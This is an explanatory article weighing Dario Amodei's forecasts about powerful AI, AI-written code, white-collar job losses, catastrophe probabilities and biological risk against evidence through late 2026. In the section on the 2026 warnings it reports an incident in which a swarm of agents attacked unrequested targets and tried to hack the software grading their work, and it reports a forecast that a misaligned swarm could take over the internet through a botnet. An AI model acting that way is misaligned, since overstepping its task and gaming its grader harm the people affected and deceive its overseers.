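# Are Dario Amodei's forecasts about AI sincere warnings or hype?

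## What has Amodei forecast, and how sure did he say he was?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Since co-founding the company, he has forecast AI that outdoes Nobel laureates, AI that writes nearly all code, heavy losses of office jobs and a serious chance of catastrophe. He trained as a biophysicist, worked at Google Brain and then became vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six colleagues.

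Critics such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, a technology investor and White House adviser, have called forecasts like Amodei's marketing, fear-mongering, delusion or a bid for favourable regulation. Hype here means a claim that goes beyond the speaker's evidence or belief because the exaggeration benefits the speaker. A sincere warning is a forecast of harm that the speaker believes and makes so that others can prepare, even if it turns out to be wrong or profitable. Whether a forecast came true, whether Amodei believed it and whether it helped Anthropic are therefore separate questions. All of them depend on what he actually said, which is often weaker than the headline version.

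### Powerful AI

In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good AI could do, defined the thing whose arrival he was forecasting. He dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that matches people across the board) and writes "powerful AI" instead. By that he means a system with all of these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
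- It can use every channel open to a person who works remotely, such as text, video, mouse, keyboard and internet, and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
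- The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei sums up the AI he forecasts as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a demanding standard, since a system that can prove famous theorems but can't do a week of ordinary office work without help would not meet it.

Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and said in the same sentence that it could take much longer. He gave no probability for 2026, and for the rest of the essay he assumed that powerful AI would come reasonably soon. He said that he meant his predictions "earnestly and sincerely" and that everything in them "could very easily be wrong".

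He was more definite on 10 March 2025, in an interview before an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank. In the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says that existing trends will produce such systems in "another two years, three years, maybe four years", or between March 2027 and March 2029. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". In the alternative he described, the technology stalls, perhaps within months, and people spend the next decade laughing at him.

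Amodei bases his dates on extrapolation. Around 2019, he and some of his colleagues at OpenAI found that models trained with more computation and more data, using fairly simple algorithms, get better at cognitive tasks of all kinds. Researchers now call these patterns scaling laws. Amodei and his colleagues bet that the trend would hold as the cost of training a model rose from thousands of dollars to billions. At the Council he argued that it had already produced models that could converse and help with programming, and that a few more years of it would produce models that match Nobel laureates. He left a 20 to 30 percent chance that the trend would break.

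### Code

Amodei made his best-known short-range forecast the same evening. Michael Froman, the Council's president, had asked what AI would do to employment, and Amodei pointed to programming as the field where AI was moving fastest. He said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code, and that "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In a year, he said, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it.

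The second sentence is weaker than the first, though people often run them together. In the first, Amodei gave a number and a window (June to September 2025), qualified by "I think". In the second he used "may" and "essentially", so he said the outcome was possible by March 2026, not that it was probable.

Amodei didn't specify in either sentence whose code he meant. He could have meant Anthropic's own, that of firms already using AI tools, or all software, though the phrase "a world where" suggests the last. Nor did he separate merged code, which a team has accepted into its shared codebase, from throwaway scripts and drafts, which AI produces in bulk. Both omissions matter a good deal for checking the forecast.

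Amodei said programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to code that others had written, and judge whether a design was secure. While those tasks remained, he expected AI to make human programmers more productive. He thought AI would eventually pick off "all those little islands" too, but he gave no date. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI's risks, he said that writing all of the code and doing a software engineer's whole job are "very different things", so his forecast about code did not imply that programmers would be out of work.

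### Jobs

Amodei's forecast about employment appeared on 28 May 2025 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column, based on an interview at his San Francisco office. According to the reporters' paraphrase, which they attributed with "Amodei told us", AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The word "bloodbath" in the headline is also the reporters' and does not appear in his quoted remarks.

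Amodei's quotes in the Axios column are partly less certain and partly more certain than its paraphrase of him. The only unemployment figure it quotes from him is in a scenario where cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios called this one very possible scenario. But Amodei also said, without hedging, that most workers "are unaware that this is about to happen".

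In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei later wrote that he had predicted AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" within one to five years. This confirms the fraction, the window and the "could" in his earlier forecast, though he left out the unemployment figure. Elsewhere in the essay he speaks of half of these jobs "being disrupted", and in a footnote he says he thinks AI "will disrupt" them. "Will" is firmer than "could", but a disrupted job may only be a changed one, so the essay can be read as making two rather different forecasts. He said the window runs to five years, even though he expected powerful AI sooner, because companies take time to adopt new technology. He also objected to readers who took him to mean that AI was already displacing workers, which he agreed was probably not happening.

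Amodei never gave a percentage for how likely his jobs forecast was to come true. He came closest in September 2025, when he said that with progress this fast "you can't be sure", but that the outcome was "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic felt a need to warn the world (Axios, *Washington's next big debate*, 2025).

### Catastrophe

Amodei's estimates of the probability of catastrophe go back further than the figure most people quote. At a Fortune conference on 10 July 2023, an interviewer asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Oreskovic (2023) reported his answer in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. He guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". By that October his upper figure had risen. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All*, a newsletter and podcast episode, quoted him as giving a 10 to 25 percent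 chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The 10 to 25 percent range is therefore his own, and he described the outcome more clearly there than with any of his other estimates.

Amodei gave a single figure on 17 September 2025, at an Axios event in Washington. Jim VandeHei, the outlet's chief executive, asked for his "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he replied "I really hate that term" and then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, against 75 percent that they go "really, really well". The 25 percent is at the top of the range he gave in 2023. His two figures add up to 100 percent and leave no room for a middling outcome, which suggests a round number given on stage more than a worked estimate.

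What the 25 percent covers is unclear. Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei did not say that. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets the figure more broadly, including threats to societal systems and badly misused AI. A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) placed the figure next to the 10 to 20 percent that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, gives for human extinction. Going by the words each man used, they were estimating different things, so Amodei's higher number does not show that he is more pessimistic than Hinton.

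Nobody can tell from the outcome, even in principle, whether Amodei's 25 percent estimate was sensible. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A 25 percent forecast of a bad outcome scores 0.0625 if all goes well and 0.5625 if it does not, and either result is compatible with the estimate having been sensible. A good outcome would also be very weak evidence for a sceptic who put the risk at 1 percent. The sceptic gave that outcome a 99 percent chance and Amodei gave it 75, so it would favour the sceptic by 0.99/0.75, or about 1.3 to 1. Scoring works over many forecasts, where about a quarter of the events rated at 25 percent should occur, but powerful AI will arrive only once. Amodei also set no deadline, so there is no date on which a good outcome could be declared final.

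Amodei himself objects to treating the number as a fixed fact. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) described people who imagine AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. He called this fundamentally the wrong way to look at it, because the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He wrote that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. On that view, 25 percent is at most a guess about how well people will behave, and a successful warning would lower it. This is reasonable, but it also makes the forecast harder to test, since a good outcome could mean either that people averted the danger or that it never existed.

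### The warnings of 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), written from an advance copy, presented it as a warning that superhuman AI will do civilization-level damage unless someone intervenes quickly and well. Amodei asked readers to picture 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He then listed what a national security adviser should fear: the AI systems could turn on humanity, terrorists could use them, a dictator or company could use them to seize power, they could upend the economy, or rapid change could cause unforeseen harm.

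Amodei wrote of these concerns that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He rejected the idea that AI misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their makers did not intend) is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". He thought "our odds are good" if people act decisively.

He was much surer about timing. He saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. He wrote that if the trend continued, AI would surpass people at almost every task within a few years, and he ruled out a longer wait. He presented the one-to-two-year estimate as a repeat of what he had written in 2024, but counting from January 2026 moves the earliest date from 2026 to 2027.

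In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. According to Fortune (2026), he said in that interview that he believed "we could have" the country of geniuses in one to two years, but was less certain how soon large revenues would follow. He put the chance of having it within ten years at 90 percent, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview.

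Amodei's warnings became more urgent over the year. In a June essay he wrote that new models had shown very real risks to cybersecurity, that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, was his most specific warning and gave two reasons for new alarm. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. In January he had written that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously; by September he saw the process starting across the industry. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work.

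Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei described it as "my worry" that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast of a capability, to arrive between March and September 2027. He gave no probability that any swarm would use it, so the forecast would not be refuted if the internet were still intact in October 2027.

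He proposed pacing the frontier, which means slowing gains in the most advanced AI, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In January he had called even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and saw a way only to slow it slightly.

The same September essay opens with a hopeful forecast on a similar scale, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. The table lists the forecasts in date order and converts any window he gave in months or years to calendar dates.

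| Claim | Made | Window | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "will go wrong" | July 2023 | None | "Maybe 10% or 20%" |
| Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | By October 2023 | None | 10–25% |
| Powerful AI | October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | "Could"; might take much longer |
| Powerful AI | March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | "Maybe 70 or 80 percent" |
| AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | "I think" |
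| AI writes essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | "May" |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | "Could"; later "likely enough" to warn |
| Unemployment of 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | "Could", in the reporters' paraphrase |
| Things go "really, really badly" | September 2025 | None | 25% |
| Powerful AI | January 2026 | January 2027 to January 2028; "the next few" years | "Decent chance"; "very strong chance" |
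| AI autonomously builds its successor | January 2026 | January 2027 to January 2028 | "May" |
| Country of geniuses in a datacenter | February 2026 | By February 2036 | 90% |
| Misaligned swarm able to take over the internet | September 2026 | March to September 2027 | "My worry"; "could" |
| Most major diseases cured | September 2026 | 2031 to 2036 | "Could" |

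## Have his forecasts about AI's abilities come true?

Amodei's forecast about code is the easiest to check because its deadline passed in September 2025. Whether it came true depends on whose code he meant.

### Ninety percent of the code

If he meant all software, as the phrase "a world where" suggests, he was wrong by a wide margin. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, published after the six-month mark, compared the forecast with the shares of code written by AI that large companies had disclosed, which were more than 25 percent at Google in late 2024 and about 30 percent at Microsoft in April 2025. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a similar figure from researchers who used a model trained to recognise AI-written code on GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored.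 They found that AI-assisted coding in the United States had reached nearly 30 percent by the end of 2024.

AI's share of code has grown quickly since, though nobody has measured it for the whole industry. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) puts it at 51.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4 percent in the first, based on developers' own estimates at more than 400 companies. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) draws on a survey of over 15,000 professional developers, who said agents wrote about 47 percent of their code outright on average. Only about 22 percent said agents wrote more than 80 percent. At Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

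Counts of declared AI use are far lower. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind widely used open-source software and finds an explicit AI label on 5.32 percent of the changes made in July 2026. That figure is a minimum, since many programmers don't label AI's work. The surveys may overstate AI's share, but neither gives a figure near 90 percent, even though developers answered both more than six months after the deadline.

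The forecast looks better for Amodei if it applies only to Anthropic's own code. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked that version in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* in October 2025, seven months after Amodei spoke. He mainly counted merged code of the kind that employees write or might otherwise have written, and left out one-off scripts and the synthetic data that models generate for training. He relied on Amodei's public remarks (including a claim to Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the forecast had come true), a statement by an Anthropic employee at a conference, and private conversations with staff.

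Greenblatt concluded that AI was writing about 50 percent of merged lines across the company and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. If he counted all useful code, including scripts run only once, he thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. These were informed estimates made without measurements.

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026, according to figures Anthropic later published in *When AI builds itself*. The second figure is conservative, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's contributions and some of the remaining lines are also machine-generated. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90 percent in January 2026. Boris Cherny, who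 runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that same month that it was "pretty much 100%".

Greenblatt's figure of 50 percent is consistent with this record. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says Anthropic produced 2.5 times as many lines of code per person in the last quarter of 2025 as it had before. If staff had kept writing as much by hand as before, AI would have written 1.5 of every 2.5 lines, or 60 percent.

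Anthropic has since reported passing 90 percent. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline from the documents Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. A Chinese financial news item, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), cites an amended filing, which says that Claude wrote over 90 percent of contributions to the codebase in September 2026. A company can face legal liability for false statements in such a filing, so this is better evidence than a remark on stage. It means the forecast came true at Anthropic up to 18 months after Amodei made it, instead of three to six.

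The forecast is most accurate when read as a claim about some teams. By Greenblatt's account, AI was writing 90 percent of the code on some teams within about a month of the deadline. But Amodei was describing the world at large, and few people would have been startled to hear that some teams at an AI company would soon let AI write most of their code.

Greenblatt estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei, reading the forecast as a claim about Anthropic. A forecast of "three to six months" suggests a median of about 4.5 months, meaning a 50 percent chance that the event happens sooner. Some of the remaining probability falls between 4.5 and 6 months, so Greenblatt credited Amodei with roughly 65 percent for "by month six" and 35 percent for "not by then". A rival who had given "not by then" 70 percent would have assigned twice Amodei's probability to what happened, and would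 gain log2(0.70/0.35) = 1 bit of credit over him. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail, and guessed that he would have won a little over 1 bit.

One bit is weak evidence, since somebody who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour the rival by only 2 to 1. Even a rival who had been certain of failure would have gained only log2(1/0.35), or about 1.5 bits. The length of the delay counts more heavily against Amodei's forecast. If the chance of reaching 90 percent had been the same every month, a median of 4.5 months would leave only about a 12 percent chance of waiting more than 14 months. In month 14, Anthropic was still reporting "more than 80 percent". Greenblatt, who expected 9 to 15 months, was also slightly too optimistic.

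### Why the share of code is a poor measure of progress

Amodei's forecast was about who writes the code, but people tend to hear it as a forecast of how much faster the work goes. AI's share of the code can grow much more than productivity does. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity over quality. The amended filing reports a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to 金融界. If the two figures are comparable, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and it is hard to believe that the code's usefulness rose as much.

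In a July 2026 note, Kwa estimated how much the eightfold increase in code had raised researchers' output, though some of his METR colleagues disagree with the note. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not helped with the other half. In the simplest economic model of that situation, output rises by the square root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code means about 2.8 times the output. Kwa lowered his estimate to about 2.5 times to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

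The gain could be even lower, because AI can pad code. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long, which is Kwa's central guess, the gain falls to about 2-fold. AI research also needs computing power, which faster coding does not supply. A 2.8-fold gain for researchers speeds up research as a whole by only about 1.8 times, according to a formula of Greenblatt's that accounts for computing power. In April 2026, Anthropic itself judged that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

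The gap is wider outside the AI companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms and compared early adopters of AI tools with later ones. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30 percent, but the effect on finished software was too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12 percent. The extra code accumulated in review, where colleagues took longer to check it and sent more of it back.

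Amodei made a bolder forecast at Davos in January 2026. Nolan reported him as saying that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which puts the deadline at January 2027. The nearest available measure is from September, when Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Research is broader than software engineering, so the forecast could still be closer to the truth than that figure suggests. But AI has not yet taken over the whole job at Anthropic, where it writes nine-tenths of the code and leads about a quarter of the research.

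### How close is powerful AI?

Amodei's main forecast can't be judged right or wrong yet, because the window he gave in March 2025 runs from March 2027 to March 2029. He gave his earlier date, "as early as 2026", only as a possibility, and it has nearly passed. He doesn't claim that powerful AI has arrived. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". We can, however, check how many of the properties in his definition of powerful AI already exist.

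Amodei's forecast that AI would prove unsolved theorems has come true, with results that would make a mathematician's career. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

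Amodei's standard, though, is to beat Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. Answers come more slowly in biology. Anthropic announced in November that its researchers, with Claude's help, had solved the structure of a large protein particle grown in bacteria and cut its purification time from about three days to 90 minutes. Claude was useful to a team of scientists, but that is still some way short of outperforming the best scientists.

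Powerful AI must also do anything a remote worker can do, with more skill than the most capable humans. The Remote Labor Index tests something close to this by giving AI agents real freelance projects and measuring how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a large rise in thirteen months, but the best agent still falls short of an ordinary professional on almost six projects in ten.

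Amodei's forecast that AI would work alone for hours, days or weeks has partly come true. Anthropic, citing METR's tests, says that models could finish software tasks that take a person about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours two years later, and that this length has lately been doubling roughly every four months. On that trend, tasks that take a person weeks would come within reach in 2027. However, a task counts as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate from a person working unsupervised.

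Models are inconsistent on much easier work too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Most errors were in visual perception. Occasionally misreading a simple picture would not rule out the ability of a Nobel laureate, but a model that did so would need supervision when operating a computer or a laboratory.

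Amodei's imagined country of geniuses requires AIs that are numerous and able to cooperate, as well as brilliant. The numbers are the easier part. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reported that agents drafted 110 million of the batches of code submitted to GitHub for review in September 2026, more than 40 percent of the total. On cooperation, Anthropic describes an experiment in which a group of Claude agents shared findings while working on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

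Choosing what to work on may be the last part of AI research that models master. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models' judgement about experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a fixed coding agent doing the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic had from its own staff's work earlier in the year. In that test, its best model proposed a better next step than the researcher 64 percent of the time when the researcher had gone astray, but only about 20 percent of the time when the researcher had chosen well. People set the goal in both tests, and as of mid-2026 Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

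Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, does not exist in December 2026. But the pace of progress over the past year makes his window of 2027 to 2029 look much less far-fetched than it did when he gave it.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun thought Amodei's timeline was unrealistic because he rejected the extrapolation behind it. In early 2025 he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), according to Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025). On the *Big Technology* podcast that March, he said it would not happen within two years and explicitly dismissed Amodei's idea of a "country of geniuses". He expected systems with huge memories that could answer almost any reasonable question but could not invent solutions to new problems.

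LeCun argues that language models learn mostly from text, which leaves out most of what a child knows about objects, space and cause. A small child takes in at least as much data through the eyes in four years as a model reads in training. In his view, the models also produce answers one piece at a time, without an internal model of the world in which to test a plan before acting, and their errors compound. If each step carries a 1 percent chance of a mistake that the system can't recover from, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of the time. He thinks more data and computation would reduce the error rate but not eliminate the problem. Other researchers share his doubts about scaling. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three-quarters of respondents agreed that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce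 AGI.

Some of LeCun's argument has held up. The visual mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* are roughly where he would expect them, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. His two-year forecast also runs until March 2027, and nothing that meets Amodei's full definition seems likely to appear by then.

The claim that AI can't invent has not held up, because models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which a system that only retrieves what others have written could not do. The argument from compounding errors has also fared badly, because the tasks that models can finish have become more than a hundred times longer in two years. Its weak point is the assumption that a system can't recover from its errors. Coding agents run their programs, detect failures and fix them.

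LeCun can fairly reply that the laboratories did more than scale up their models. They also trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them reason at length and gave them tools. If "just scaling up" excludes all that, his sentence may be true, but it is no longer a prediction about what the successors of today's language models will be unable to do. He still maintains that language models are useful but the wrong way to reach human-level intelligence. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models" that learn from video and other sensory data.

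### The 2023 warning about biological weapons

One of Amodei's risk forecasts is old enough to check. On 25 July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that, by straightforward extrapolation, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. That period ended between July 2025 and July 2026.

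He forecast a capability, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute him. The best evidence is in Anthropic's safety assessments. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* says the company could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would give significant help to people with basic technical training who sought such weapons. The release came 22 months after the testimony, slightly ahead of schedule.

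But "could not rule out" is a weaker claim than "can", and Anthropic called the step a precaution. In June 2026, with a month left in the forecast's window, Amodei still treated biological risks as something to come. The forecast was roughly right about when developers would have to take the danger seriously. No one has shown that a model without safeguards would have made an attack possible, and it would be wrong to run the experiment needed to find out.

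### Compared with other forecasters

Nobody forecast AI progress perfectly, so a forecast that was a year late should be compared with what other people predicted. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while AI experts expected slower progress than occurred. The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, missed by the most. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached 100 billion by July. Todd himself, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

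Eighteen months of unusually fast progress makes anyone who predicted fast progress look accurate, and the same leaders might look foolish after a stall. Still, their timelines in early 2025 were closer to what happened than the superforecasters' were.

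## Have the job losses he warned of arrived?

Job losses on the scale Amodei described have not arrived. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, below the 10 to 20 percent he forecast. But employers are hiring fewer young people for some of the office jobs he was most worried about. The period his forecast covers runs until May 2030.

### Why Amodei expects AI to be different

Economists have a standard reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment. When a machine takes over part of a job, the product gets cheaper, customers buy more of it, and employers need people for the parts the machine can't do. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient.

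Suppose AI makes lawyers ten times as productive and legal work gets much cheaper. If clients then want 20 times as much of it, law firms need twice as many lawyers. If they want only five times as much, half the lawyers lose their jobs. The standard case therefore depends on how much extra work people will buy and whether any of it still needs lawyers.

Amodei doubts that this will protect workers from AI. In his January 2026 essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. Earlier machines replaced people at particular kinds of work, and those people could move to other kinds. AI is reaching many occupations at once, and the new jobs that would normally appear are often mental work that AI can also do. It is also getting better within each occupation.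 *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha's summary of the essay, describes Amodei's worry that AI will outcompete people below a certain level of ability whatever their profession, which would make retraining much less useful.

Amodei also wrote in June 2026 that AI's pace may overwhelm the ways the economy usually adapts, such as the Jevons paradox. New demand takes time to appear, and people take years to train for a new career. A model that can't do the new job when they start training may be able to do it by the time they finish.

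### The unemployment rate

The US labour force was 170.7 million people in October 2026, and 7.1 million of them, about 4.2 percent, were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). In a labour force of that size, 10 percent unemployment is 17 million people and 20 percent is 34 million. To reach even 10 percent by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 240,000 a month. That is possible, since the US rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Reaching 20 percent by May 2030 would take an increase of about 650,000 a month.

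Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 percent because people left the workforce, which has shrunk by 1 million over the past year. Statisticians don't count people as unemployed once they stop looking for work, so the rate can understate job losses. But in October, 6.0 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, and counting all of them as unemployed would raise the rate to about 7.4 percent, which still isn't close to Amodei's numbers.

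White-collar workers as a whole are doing fairly well. Unemployment among people with a bachelor's degree or more was 2.6 percent in October, and professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs in a year. Neither figure rules out trouble for beginners, because they are a small part of both groups.

### What Anthropic's own economist found

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has looked for AI's effect in the occupations where it should appear first, using a method he and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff published through Anthropic in March 2026. They used a government database of the tasks in about 800 occupations and counted a task as covered if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people were already using Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude did on its own got full weight, and tasks where it assisted a person got half. They then averaged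 the task scores for each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, such as cooks and lifeguards, had none.

McCrory and Massenkoff then used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers with no exposure. The gap between the groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the researchers could not distinguish the change from zero. Their method should detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so it would have clearly picked up a recession confined to white-collar work that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 percent.

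In July 2026 McCrory repeated the comparison with newer data and again found no relative rise. He added, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", or at least not because of AI. This is evidence against the claim that mass displacement has begun, and journalists presented it as a rebuttal of Amodei, his boss. But McCrory's forecast ends in July 2027 and Amodei's in May 2030, so both could prove right.

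McCrory's explanation is that AI still needs people. No occupation in the database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and users who know more about a subject succeed more often and recover better from Claude's mistakes. People also get better results after six months of practice. He argued that this would not happen if AI were good enough on its own, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), which preserves parts of his essay. In September he added that large companies must reorganise their data before AI can do much for them, as 赵 reported in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. This second explanation is less reassuring, because companies will eventually finish reorganising.

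### Young workers

McCrory and Massenkoff did find that people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. They found no such fall among older workers. Unemployment figures can easily miss the fall among young people, because a graduate who has never held a job has no previous occupation for the survey to record.

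The best-known evidence about young workers comes from a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It used records from the payroll company ADP to track the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent from November 2022 to June 2026 in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (89/110 = 0.81), which is the study's headline figure.

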